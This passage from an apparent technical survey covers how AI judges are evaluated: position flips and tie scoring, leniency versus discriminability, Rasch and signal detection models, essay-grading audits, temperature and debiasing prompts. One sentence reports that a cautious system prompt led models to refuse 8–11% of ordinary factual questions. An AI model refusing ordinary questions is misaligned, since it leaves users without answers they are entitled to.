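Combining the tie rates with the consistency rates shows that the judges called a tie in both orders on only about 1% of pairs or fewer. For every judge, at least 91% of the recorded ties came from pairs on which the judge gave different verdicts in the two orders. Some of these were flips and others were ties in one order only, but the consistency rate doesn't separate them.

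Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged about 500 of the pairs three times in each order, and the result under the tie rule never changed. Random variation therefore doesn't explain its ties. Its overall tie rate was 14.9%, so the order must have had a systematic effect on many pairs, in one direction or both.

Han and Kim also score the same tie in two different ways. It counts as half a win for each side when they rank models, but always as a disagreement when they measure agreement with people, because they excluded the votes in which people declared a tie. GPT-6 Luna therefore couldn't have agreed with people on more than 78% of pairs, however good its other verdicts were.

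Scoring flipped verdicts as ties can hide a large difference between judges. In Usami and colleagues' test of 60 equally good pairs, this rule would record 58 ties for Llama 3.1 8B and 60 for Qwen2.5-32B, although all 58 of Llama's were flips and only 5 of Qwen's were.

### When flips are more common for some answers

If a judge's flips affect every comparison equally, scoring them as ties, with half credit to each model, narrows the gaps between models but doesn't change their order. If the judge flips more often on one model's answers, this scoring can make the judge appear to prefer one model over another.

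This happened in data from a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues, who reported that language models prefer text written by language models to text written by people, and called this AI–AI bias. Five models described products, academic papers and films, and the same five chose between each model's description and a human one, in both orders. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the results to test whether models also favour their own writing. The analysis counts choices over both orders, which is equivalent to scoring a flip as half a win.

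Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over the human ones 63% of the time. For the other models' descriptions the figure was about 83%, a difference of −0.195, so Llama appeared to disfavour its own writing. But it had chosen by position on 72% of the pairs that contained its own text, compared with 26% of the others. Each of those pairs adds exactly half a win. The reported figures imply that Llama preferred its own text on about 96% of the remaining pairs and the other models' text on about 94%, so that

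own text: 0.72 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.96 ≈ 0.63

other models' text: 0.26 × 0.5 + 0.74 × 0.94 ≈ 0.83

The extra position-following thus lowered Llama's share for its own text from about 0.83 to 0.63. On pairs decided by content, the difference was +0.019. Mixtral 8x22B showed the opposite error, as its apparent preference for its own product descriptions shrank from 0.121 to 0.002.

These distortions largely cancelled each other out. Over the four sets of comparisons Żatuchin could check, the average difference was −0.026 with the flips and −0.025 without them. The wider conclusion, that the data show no detectable preference for a model's own text, doesn't depend on how the flips are scored.

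The +0.019 isn't a corrected estimate, however. There were 109 products, so Llama decided only about 30 of its own descriptions by content. A judge with a constant position bias also flips most often when its preference is weak, so Llama's 72% flip rate could mean that it had a weaker preference for its own descriptions over the human ones. Dropping the flips would discard that evidence.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family. Judges from four families flipped their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs. When each flip was scored as a tie (0.5), judges gave their own family 0.067 more support than other families. On consistent pairs alone, the difference was 0.211.

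Dilution by flips explains only part of the gap between 0.067 and 0.211. If flips were spread evenly, removing them would raise the estimate to only about 0.067/0.446, or 0.15. The rest of the increase must come from a change in how much each pair and judge contributes to the estimate. Gemma flipped on 78.8% of pairs and Qwen on 42.1%, so Qwen supplies many more of the consistent pairs. Awuni and colleagues therefore warn against treating 0.211 as a corrected estimate or a bound.

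### Benchmarks with and without ties

Whether the tie rule appears to help can depend on the benchmark's labels. Soumik (2026), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, tested nine strategies for reducing bias on five judges. One strategy swapped the answers and applied the tie rule. A tie earned credit only when the trusted label was also a tie.

On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, the rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points, from 63.5% to 68.2%. The other four judges gained 0.7 to 3 points, none of them significantly. On 200 adversarial pairs from LLMBar, where the worse answer is superficially appealing, all five judges lost accuracy. Gemini Flash lost 1.5 points and GPT-4o lost 11.1. (The paper's text gives a range of 3 to 13 points, but the results for swapping alone run from 1.5 to 11.1.)

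The human labels explain much of this contrast. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while Gemini Flash called only 4% ties. The tie rule raised the model's share of ties to 13%. Apart from variation between calls, the rule can only keep a verdict or turn it into a tie, so it can add matches with the human labels only on pairs that people called ties.

Every pair in LLMBar has a better answer, so a tie is always wrong. Scoring flipped verdicts as ties can therefore turn a right verdict into a wrong one but can't correct a wrong one. This made the losses in accuracy almost guaranteed, so they don't show that swapping the order of the answers made the judges less able to find the better one.

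Soumik argues against half credit because it would inflate agreement and because systems that use the verdicts need a definite answer. But if a system that must choose breaks ties by tossing a coin, it will be right half the time, which is what half credit assumes.

The MT-Bench counts also show a position bias that a test with identical answers had missed. Scoring Gemini 2.5 Pro's flipped verdicts as ties reduced wins for the answer originally shown first from 214 to 180, but wins for the other answer only from 174 to 166, so most of the new ties replaced verdicts for the first position. Soumik had concluded that position bias was negligible after finding that judges almost never named a winner between identical answers.

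Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict worked better on LLMBar. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74% to 87% and three other judges' by 3 to 4 points, but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged. On MT-Bench, the best result was 71%, from Gemini Flash with step-by-step reasoning, a scoring rubric and the tie rule together. For Claude, that combination produced ties on 12.5% of pairs, versus 32.8% with the tie rule alone, so the better prompting had left fewer flipped verdicts for the rule to score as ties.

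### When abstaining is cheap

The best defence of the tie rule is that some tasks don't need a winner for every pair. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measure the cost of a voting rule as

loss = share of wrong verdicts + c × share of abstentions

where c is the cost of abstaining and a wrong verdict costs 1. The judge in the worked example gives a wrong verdict on 25% of pairs if it sees each pair once in a random order. Under the tie rule, it is wrong on 2.25% and abstains on 45.5%. The tie rule therefore has the lower loss whenever c is below 0.5.

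The penalty for abstaining, c, can be much lower than that when a developer is collecting preferences to train a model, because the developer can discard the flipped pairs and generate more. Only about 4% of the remaining labels would be wrong, instead of 25%. But flips are more common between close answers, so the training set would contain too many easy comparisons. If flipped pairs go to a human reviewer instead, c depends on the cost of the reviewer's time relative to the harm an error does.

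Feng, Meng and colleagues use a simple model to show that position bias can even prevent errors under such a rule. A judge votes four times, twice in each order, and abstains if the vote is split evenly. Its votes are right 60% of the time on average. If order has no effect, the final verdict is right 48% of the time and wrong 18% of the time. If the judge is always right in one order and right 20% of the time in the other, the final verdict is right only 36% of the time but never wrong, because the judge abstains the other 64% of the time.

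Lowering the temperature of a real judge, Qwen3.6-27B, from 1 to 0 produced a similar trade-off. Even splits rose from 19% to 39% of votes. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points when even splits were treated as abstentions, but rose by 8.0 points when they were decided by a coin toss. Neither change was clearly different from zero on the 40 items tested, although the 9.84-point gap between them was.

At the lower temperature, wrong verdicts fell by 12.8 points and abstentions rose by 14.7. If an abstention counts as c times the loss of a wrong verdict, the estimated loss fell for any c below about 0.87. The uncertainty was large, so the data firmly support a reduction only when c is below 0.165.

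### What to report

A study that uses the tie rule should report at least three counts separately: flips to the first position, flips to the second, and ties the judge declared in both orders. Pairs with a declared tie in only one order need a fourth count, because they are neither flips nor agreed ties. All of these counts come from the two calls the rule already requires. Norman and colleagues similarly recommend measuring consistency and bias together.

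Scoring a flipped verdict as a tie discards which position the judge favored, and that can be very informative. In five sets of Qwen3.6-27B's votes at temperature 0, Feng, Meng and colleagues found 929 even splits between the two answers. In 905 of them, the judge had chosen the answer shown first in all four calls.

When trusted labels are available and the judge can't declare ties, the separate counts are enough to recover the hit and false-alarm rates:

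H = better answer twice + first position twice

F = worse answer twice + first position twice

For the judge in the worked example, H is 52.25 + 42.75 = 95% and F is 2.25 + 42.75 = 45%, and d′ and c can be calculated from these two rates. The calculation doesn't require the calls to be independent. If the study reports the flipped verdicts only as 45.5% ties, H − F is still known, because it equals the share of pairs where the judge picked the better answer twice minus the share where it picked the worse answer twice. But H + F is lost, and both d′ and c depend on it.

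## How is leniency separated from the ability to grade?

Swapping the answers can't reveal leniency in single-answer grading, because there is only one answer to show. If a judge passes 74% of a model's answers, the answers may be good, the judge may be lenient, or both. Let g be the share of answers that are good. Then

pass rate = g × H + (1 − g) × F

Judge B, which passes 98% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, would pass 74% of a set in which half the answers were good. Judge A, which passes 84% and 16%, would pass 74% only if about 85% of the answers were good. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out the extreme case, in which a judge that passes everything reports 100% whatever the true accuracy. A high mean score can likewise result from a lenient judge or from good answers.

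Trusted labels let an analyst separate leniency from grading ability by measuring the hit rate H and false-alarm rate F directly. Without labels, an analyst can have several judges grade the same answers, but this shows only which judges are more lenient than others.

### Judges that accept most bad answers

Researchers have found many lenient AI judges by comparing their verdicts with trusted labels. Most of the 14 judges that Jain and colleagues tested on feedback for student programs were very lenient, and their pass rates were unreliable. Qwen Coder Plus wrote valid feedback 92.8% of the time, but the judges' estimates of that rate ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%.

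Voting didn't remove the leniency, because the judges shared it. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues then rejected any feedback that at least four of the 14 judges had rejected. This rule caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. Those rates imply a d′ of about 1.2, so even the stricter panel was poor at telling valid feedback from invalid.

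Some judges' main fault is poor discrimination rather than leniency. On the VerifyBench benchmark, the smallest model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) accepted about 88% of the items it should have accepted and 78.6% of those it should have rejected, so its d′ was only about 0.37. Moving its criterion to the midpoint would give it an accuracy of about 57% on a balanced set, compared with 85% for judge B.

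*OSReward* (2026) tested judges of AI agents that operate computers, and plotted how often each judge recognised a success against how often it recognised a failure. Most judges accepted almost everything, including failures, while a smaller group that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku was strict. False accepts outnumbered false rejects by three to one across all judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. These ratios also depend on how many tasks had failed, so the two recognition rates are better evidence of leniency.

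Accurate judges can also differ greatly in leniency. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter*, gave ten recent models a hard question, an AI's answer and the correct answer, and asked whether the AI was right. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but the share of errors that were false accepts differed by up to 56 percentage points between models. Most of the labels used to score the judges came from the judges themselves. When at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model and settings agreed, their majority verdict became the label, so any leniency that the models shared would be hard to detect.

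### The many-facet Rasch model

Exam boards face the same problem when different people mark different essays. A common tool for it is the many-facet Rasch model, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply to people's ratings of AI output. The model predicts how likely a judge is to give a score of k rather than k − 1:

log[P(k)/P(k − 1)] = θ − ρ − δ − τₖ

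- θ is the quality of the answer.
- ρ is the severity of the judge. A lenient judge has a negative ρ.
- δ is the difficulty of the dimension. For example, a high score for coverage may be harder to earn than a high score for coherence.
- τₖ is the threshold for the step from k − 1 to k. The step from 6 to 7 may be harder than the step from 3 to 4.

All four terms are in log-odds, so they can be added and subtracted. Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.5, the dimension has a difficulty of 0.5 and the threshold between 3 and 4 is also 0.5. For a judge with a severity of 0, the log-odds of giving a 4 rather than a 3 are 0.5, so a judge who gives one of those two scores gives the 4 about 62% of the time. A judge with a severity of 1 does so about 38% of the time. Raising the answer's quality by 1 would exactly offset the second judge's severity, so it is impossible to tell from one judge's scores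 alone whether the answers are poor or the judge is severe.

Judges who grade some of the same answers can be put on one scale. Suppose judge X grades answers 1 to 50 and judge Y grades answers 41 to 90. If Y's scores on the ten shared answers imply quality 1 unit lower than X's do, the model gives Y a severity 1 unit higher than X's and adjusts the scores of Y's other answers to match. A third judge who shares answers only with Y can be placed on the same scale. But if X and Y had no answers in common and no other judge linked them, adding 1 to Y's severity and to the quality of all Y's answers would leave every prediction unchanged. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend several ratings per answer, such as three to five, and warn that the extra ratings don't help if separate groups of raters never grade the same material.

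Severity is relative even when all the judges are linked, because adding 1 to every judge's severity and every answer's quality leaves the predicted verdicts unchanged. The analyst must therefore choose a zero, usually the average judge or a human reference. If the average judge is the zero, leniency that all the judges share is counted as higher answer quality. A Rasch model fitted only to the verdicts of Jain and colleagues' judges would have ranked them by severity without showing that nearly all were lenient.

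### When judges discriminate unequally

The basic model assumes that all judges discriminate equally well, because it gives quality the same effect on every judge's log-odds. If some judges discriminate less well, they can look severe or lenient depending on which answers they grade.

Suppose two judges give pass or fail verdicts on answers with a quality of either +1.5 or −1.5, and both have their criterion at the midpoint. The first responds fully to quality and passes 82% of the good answers and 18% of the bad. The second responds a third as strongly and passes 62% of the good and 38% of the bad. When half the answers are good, both judges pass half of them, so the model's severity estimates are equal. When nine in ten are good, the first judge passes 75% and the second 60%. The model's severity estimate is then higher for the second judge, although its criterion hasn't moved.

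The restriction is deliberate. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) explains that Rasch measurement requires the scale to work the same way whichever judges and items produce the data. Analysts in this tradition treat a poor fit as a warning about a judge or an item instead of adding parameters to improve the fit.

Signal detection models for raters make the opposite choice and give each judge its own discriminability. In Lawrence DeCarlo's version, every answer belongs to a true score class that the analyst can't observe. The judge perceives the class with some noise and compares the result with a set of criteria, one between each pair of neighbouring scores:

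P(score ≤ k, given class η) = F(cₖ − d × η)

F is a cumulative distribution function such as the logistic, d is the perceived distance between neighbouring classes in units of the judge's noise, and cₖ is the criterion between scores k and k + 1. A lenient judge has low criteria, and a judge that has trouble telling the classes apart has a small d. A judge that avoids extreme scores has its lowest and highest criteria far apart.

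Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's version of the Rasch model also lets the thresholds vary by judge, and they take widely spaced thresholds as a sign that a judge keeps to the middle of the scale. But the model assumes that a judge's scores respond fully to quality, so a judge whose scores barely respond would also get widely spaced thresholds. Distinguishing the two cases requires a separate discriminability term.

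Later work extends the signal detection approach. *Studies of a Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Constructed Response Scoring* (DeCarlo, 2010) makes it the first level of a hierarchical model and applies it to several tests from the testing company ETS. *A Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Rater Scoring* (DeCarlo and Zhou, 2020) drops the assumption that a rater separates all neighbouring classes equally well, since a rater may easily tell a 1 from a 2 but confuse 3s and 4s. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* gives each annotator of racist texts a discrimination parameter and a set of thresholds. It also groups annotators with similar views, so that disagreement about what counts as racism isn't treated as error.

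These models can estimate discriminability without trusted labels because judges who can tell the classes apart tend to agree. The models usually assume that judges' errors are independent once the true class is fixed, which is doubtful for AI judges. On all seven sets of graded scores in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the AI judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. A model that estimated the true classes from such a panel would count some shared errors as correct and overstate how well the judges discriminate.

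### An audit of AI essay graders

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), the largest of the 2026 audits, registered its hypotheses in advance and had 12 AI judges each grade the same 977 Portuguese essays three times. The essays were practice for ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam. Eleven of the judges also graded 1,400 English essays that two trained people had already scored. Because no grades were missing, the judges' average scores could confirm the Rasch model's ranking of their severity.

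The table shows five of the judges on the Portuguese essays, which are scored out of 1,000. "Typical error" is the root mean square difference from the human score. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the error that remains after removing the judge's average difference.

| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score | Typical error | Error without the average difference |
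|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 181 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 | 163 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

Sonnet 4.6 had the largest typical error of the 12 judges, but the smallest after removing its severity. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge, and removing its leniency barely reduced its error. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because subtracting 200 points from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. All 12 correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56, while the judges' average scores differed by up to 219 points.

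None of the judges graded these essays well. Giving every essay the average human score would produce a typical error of about 180 points, close to Llama's. Some of the error may be in the human scores, which came from essay-correction websites that didn't identify the graders.

The English essays allow a better comparison with humans. On each of the four essay sets, the two trained annotators' average scores differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the 11 AI judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Part of that difference arises because a group of 11 will have a wider range than a pair, but the standard deviation of severity was still 8 to 15 times as large among the AI judges as among the annotators. All 11 AI judges were more severe than the annotators on every set.

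*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also found severe AI judges. On the ELLIPSE essays, 36.3% of human scores were level 4 or 5, but none of the five AI judges gave those levels more than 4.2% of the time. How far the judges scored below people depended on how the researchers rounded the human averages. The judges' scores were 0.46 of a level too low when half-levels were rounded up, 0.23 too low without rounding, and almost exactly right when half-levels were rounded down.

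### What a single severity figure leaves out

Severity may vary with the quality of the answer. On the Portuguese essays, Sunkavalli's judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. The judges may be reluctant to use the ends of the scale, but noise in the human scores would also produce this pattern. Essays with the lowest human scores include some that the annotator marked too low, so a second score would tend to be higher.

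Sunkavalli avoided this problem on the English essays by grouping them by one annotator's score and comparing the AI judges with the other annotator. The compression remained in two of the four essay sets, was absent in one and was reversed in the last. Where it occurs, adding a fixed number of points to every score can't fully correct it.

A fixed correction still prevents many wrong decisions at a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the Portuguese essays and wrongly passed 1%. After Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate and remove the model's average severity, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The remaining errors, on 26% of the essays, reflect disagreement about which essays were better, along with any error in the human scores.

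Repeating the grading didn't reduce this disagreement much. One or two calls were enough to make each judge's scores consistent. Even with three calls per essay, there was only one English set out of four where the best AI judge was closer to one trained annotator than the other annotator was.

Severity also changes between versions of the same model. Average scores fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. A school that changed versions between two years could mistake such a shift for a change in its students. Agreement with people also clearly changed in four of the five updates tested, although Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change severity but not agreement. Having both versions grade the same 20 essays would usually reveal four of the five shifts in severity. Detecting the smallest, 19 points, would take about 100.

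The audit's results are less settled on halo, the tendency for a judge's overall impression to influence its scores for separate qualities. In the registered comparison, AI judges seemed to show at least as much halo as trained people, but the scores came from two different exams. When Sunkavalli compared AI judges and people on the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two annotators. Sunkavalli ran this check only after seeing the first result and considers the question open. Asking for each score in a separate call roughly halved the halo in six cheaper judges.

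### The same judge can be lenient and severe

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built answers whose correct grades were known. Each answer to a science question contained a random selection of the ten points on a checklist. Zhu either left out each remaining point or replaced it with a sentence making a different claim on the same subject. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which points were present.

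On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, Haiku accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present. It therefore distinguished present from missing points well (d′ of about 4.3) but was lenient (c of about −0.9), although both estimates depend heavily on what appears to be a single false reject. The task was fairly easy, since points that were present appeared word for word.

Haiku's leniency also varied across checklist lines. Five of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those five might help more than asking Haiku to be stricter overall.

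On Sunkavalli's English essays, the same model was the most severe of the 11 judges, and its scores averaged 31% of the range below the annotators'. A judge can evidently be lenient in deciding whether a point is present but severe in deciding how many marks an essay deserves, which is a very different task. Severity also changed by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores when Sunkavalli asked for one overall score on the Portuguese essays instead of five separate ones.

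Zhu also computed KR-20, a common reliability statistic that needs no labels. It measures how consistently the checklist points rank the answers. It was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations with Haiku's error rate, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. A low value may therefore mean that the answers are similar in quality, and a high value doesn't show that the judge is accurate.

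Sachdeva and Boudol found opposite biases within a single set of questions. They used social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. They fixed each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at the values estimated from the human ratings, then estimated the severity of nine AI models on 70 comments. A high score means a more hateful comment, so a judge with low severity flags comments readily. All nine models had lower severity than the median person. Across a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag fewer comments.

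But the models were more likely to call a comment hate speech than their overall severity predicted, and generally less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the most serious questions more literally than people do. Severity also varied with the target. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. Correcting for each model's average severity would not remove these differences.

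### Which cases are hard to grade?

After a Rasch model accounts for quality, severity, difficulty and thresholds, the scores still differ from its predictions, and these differences are called residuals. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) used them to test whether the same cases are hard for people and AI judges. Eight people and 17 small open-weight models had rated 1,600 news summaries on four dimensions. The paper fitted a separate Rasch model to each group and defined the hardness of a case as the average size of its residuals.

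The human and AI judges' estimates of summary quality had a correlation of 0.37, but their estimates of hardness had a correlation of only 0.15. Limiting the comparison to the three human experts and the seven largest models raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69 but left the rank correlation for hardness at 0.09. The AI judges had the most trouble with consistency, meaning whether the article supports the summary's claims. With a common cut-off within each group, 75% of consistency cases were hard for the models and 51% were hard for people. Coherence cases were hard more often for people (57%) than for the models (35%).

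The weak match doesn't show that the AI judges graded the cases badly. Averages over so few people are noisy, which lowers any correlation. The statistical model gives each summary a single quality value for all four dimensions, so a fluent but inaccurate summary would produce large residuals even if every judge rated it correctly. But if all the AI judges made the same mistake across all four dimensions, the statistical model would count it as part of the summary's quality, and the residuals would be small.

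### Severity in human annotators

Human scores also reflect the rater's severity, and training probably affects how much. The trained annotators of the English essays differed by at most 1% of the score range. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that large testing organisations train and calibrate many career raters, whereas AI developers often hire people for short projects. In a small temporary group, one unusually severe rater can have a large effect on the scores.

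One analysis used summaries of news articles that OpenAI had collected for research on learning from human feedback. Fifteen trained annotators had rated the output of 19 sources on four seven-point scales. Most of the sources were AI systems, but the annotators also rated human-written summaries and the first three sentences of each article. Most annotators had severities near zero. Three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, and one of the severe ones also kept to the middle of the scale.

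Correcting for these differences changed the ranking. By average rating, the model T5 came first among the AI systems, scoring between the human-written summaries and the three-sentence extracts, and a system trained on human feedback came third. The Rasch model ranked two systems trained on human feedback first and second, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked strong only because lenient annotators rated them.

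That explanation is doubtful, because most annotators rated all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A severe annotator would therefore lower every system's average by a similar amount, with little effect on the ranking. Part of the change also appeared in a model without annotator terms, which moved one of the feedback-trained systems up to second among the AI systems. The rest may have arisen because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the Rasch model separately to each system. Severity is only relative, so quality estimates from separate fits are comparable only if they share a zero. The two researchers also tried a single model that included the systems as a term, but they couldn't estimate it. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

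## Do stricter prompts and higher temperatures move only the criterion?

An obvious remedy for a lenient judge is to tell it to be stricter. In signal detection theory, instructions and payoffs (the rewards and penalties for each kind of verdict) move the criterion but don't change discriminability. A judge told to be stricter should therefore move along its ROC curve. If judge A, with a d′ of 1.99, became strict enough to cut its false-alarm rate from 16% to 5%, its hit rate should fall from 84% to about 63%. A larger fall would suggest that the instruction had also made A worse at telling good answers from bad.

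### Temperature

An AI model's temperature setting also looks like a way to move the criterion. A model gives each possible next token a probability proportional to exp(logit/T), where T is the temperature. Raising T makes the probabilities more even but doesn't change the logits, much as a new payoff doesn't change an observer's evidence. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) therefore tested whether temperature moves only the criterion.

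Cacioli gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for 168,000 trials in total. The models were answering questions, not judging other models' answers. Cacioli used the average log-probability per token of an answer as the model's confidence in it. For any cut-off on that scale, the hit rate was the share of correct answers above it, and the false-alarm rate was the share of wrong answers above it. Cacioli measured discriminability by the area under the resulting ROC curve (AUC).

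The prediction failed. AUC rose by 0.071 to 0.146 between the lowest and highest temperatures, depending on the model and question set. Cacioli had set 0.016 as the largest change that would count as no change. The criterion also moved, from about −2.9 to −1.4 at the extremes. Accuracy fell, and on one question set, Llama 3 8B without instruction tuning went from 59.2% correct to 33.6%.

Changing the temperature in Cacioli's experiment also changed the answers, so AUC was measured on a different set of answers at each temperature, whereas changing the payoffs in a perception experiment leaves the stimulus the same. Cacioli attributes the higher AUC to a wider spread of confidence scores, not to better knowledge. Another plausible explanation is that many errors at high temperatures were slips onto improbable words, which are easy to detect from their low confidence scores.

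A judge of fixed answers doesn't have this problem, but temperature still changes more than its criterion. If the judge gives its verdict as a single token, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 halves the log-odds of its choice. That halves both γ and β in the logistic model, so sensitivity to quality shrinks along with position bias. The biased judge from the worked example would drop from 75% accuracy to about 67%. For such a judge, a higher temperature works like added noise. If the judge reasons before its verdict, temperature can also change the reasoning.

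The size of the AUC rise is uncertain. The automatic scorer had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, so *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) reanalysed the same trials with a fourth model added. It measured how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is correct. This barely changed between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0 for three of the four models, although accuracy fell for all four.

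### When the two curves have different widths

To drop the assumption that the two evidence curves are equally wide, let the evidence for bad answers have mean 0 and standard deviation σ_b, and the evidence for good answers have mean μ and standard deviation σ_g. With the criterion at k,

z(F) = −k/σ_b

z(H) = (μ − k)/σ_g

Eliminating k gives

z(H) = μ/σ_g + s × z(F), where s = σ_b/σ_g

A plot of z(H) against z(F), known as a z-ROC, is therefore a straight line with slope s. A slope below 1 means that the evidence varies more for good answers than for bad ones. The usual replacement for d′ is d_a, which divides μ by the root mean square of the two standard deviations:

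d_a = μ/√[(σ_b² + σ_g²)/2] = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

When s = 1, this is d′. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* prints the formula with s multiplying z(H) instead of z(F). That version would change whenever the criterion moved, even if discriminability stayed the same. The follow-up multiplies the square root by the intercept of the z-ROC line, which agrees with the derivation.

Unequal widths can make a stricter criterion look like better discriminability. Suppose a judge has a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of 1.2. With a lenient criterion, it passes 88.5% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, so d′ is 1.20. With a strict criterion, it passes 66.7% and 10%, so d′ is 1.71. Only the criterion has changed, and d_a is 1.46 both times. But calculating d_a requires the slope, which can't be estimated from a single pair of rates.

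Cacioli's first analysis found slopes below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. At a temperature of 1, on the larger set of questions, the three slopes were 0.57, 0.63 and 0.78. In the reanalysis, the slopes for all four models ranged from 0.78 to 1.18. Most of the change for the original three models was already present before Cacioli corrected the scoring, so it probably reflects how the two analyses divided the confidence scale. The first used 20 bins of equal width, and the second used eight that held about the same number of answers. Mistral's AUC at that temperature was 0.71 in the first analysis and 0.86 in the second before the correction. It is therefore unsafe to assume that the two distributions have equal widths for AI models, but the slopes depend heavily on the method.

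### Telling a model what to expect

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, ran a test closer to judging. Six open-weight models classified German texts as written by a person or by an AI. Each model was tested before and after post-training (the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant). Some prompts stated that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Laubrock calculated d′ from the model's log-odds for each text, so the estimate didn't depend on where the model switched from one answer to the other.

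Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion by 1.19 on average, and every shift was towards "AI". d′ changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. In a third of the 72 comparisons, the criterion didn't move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer regardless of the prompt. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for a fair test, the criterion clearly moved every time, while d′ clearly moved in three.

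So the textbook prediction held approximately, but not exactly. The 95% interval for the change in d′ excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons, whereas chance alone would produce about four. Many of these models also performed about as well as guessing, or worse, so the result may not carry over to a capable judge.

The criterion also moved by the wrong amount. Changing the prior from 20% to 80% should add ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds of "AI". Before post-training, models added between 0.18 and 1.40. After post-training, five of the six added between 3.67 and 10.93. Naming the human share first in the prompt reduced the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B from 10.65 to 5.61. Landy's formula gives the best criterion for a given mix of cases, but telling a model the mix evidently does not reliably move its criterion there.

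A general request for caution fit the theory's prediction even less well. In an exploratory part of the first study, Cacioli gave two models a conservative system prompt. The prompt moved the criterion by no more than 0.11 but lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25, and the models refused to answer 8% to 11% of the questions.

### Telling a judge to ignore citations

Developers often try to remove a known bias by telling the judge to ignore whatever triggers it. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested this with TraceJudgeBench, a benchmark in which one answer of each pair is plain and the other displays source titles, citation markers or quoted snippets. They wrote five prompts of increasing strictness:

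- Level 0 asks for the better answer overall and allows a tie.
- Level 1 adds a warning not to prefer an answer merely because it looks cited.
- Level 2 says to ignore citation formatting, length and polish unless they change correctness or add necessary information.
- Level 3 puts correctness first and allows completeness of support only as a tiebreaker.
- Level 4 requires a tie when both final answers are correct, even if one has better support or reasoning.

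The prompts removed the bias. On 100 pairs where the cited answer was slightly vaguer, GPT-5.5 chose it 50.5% of the time at level 0, compared with 24.5% for DeepSeek V4-Flash and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. From level 1 upwards, none of the three models chose it.

The drawback appeared in another 100 pairs, in which both final answers were correct but the cited answer left out or weakened a necessary step. Both human annotators preferred the plain answer in 91 of these pairs. The table shows how often each judge chose the plain answer. Nearly all the remaining verdicts were ties.

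| Judge | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 91% | 71.5% | 11% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 15% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 97.5% | 89.5% | 90% | 25.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 99.5% | 97% | 43% | 52% | 96.5% |

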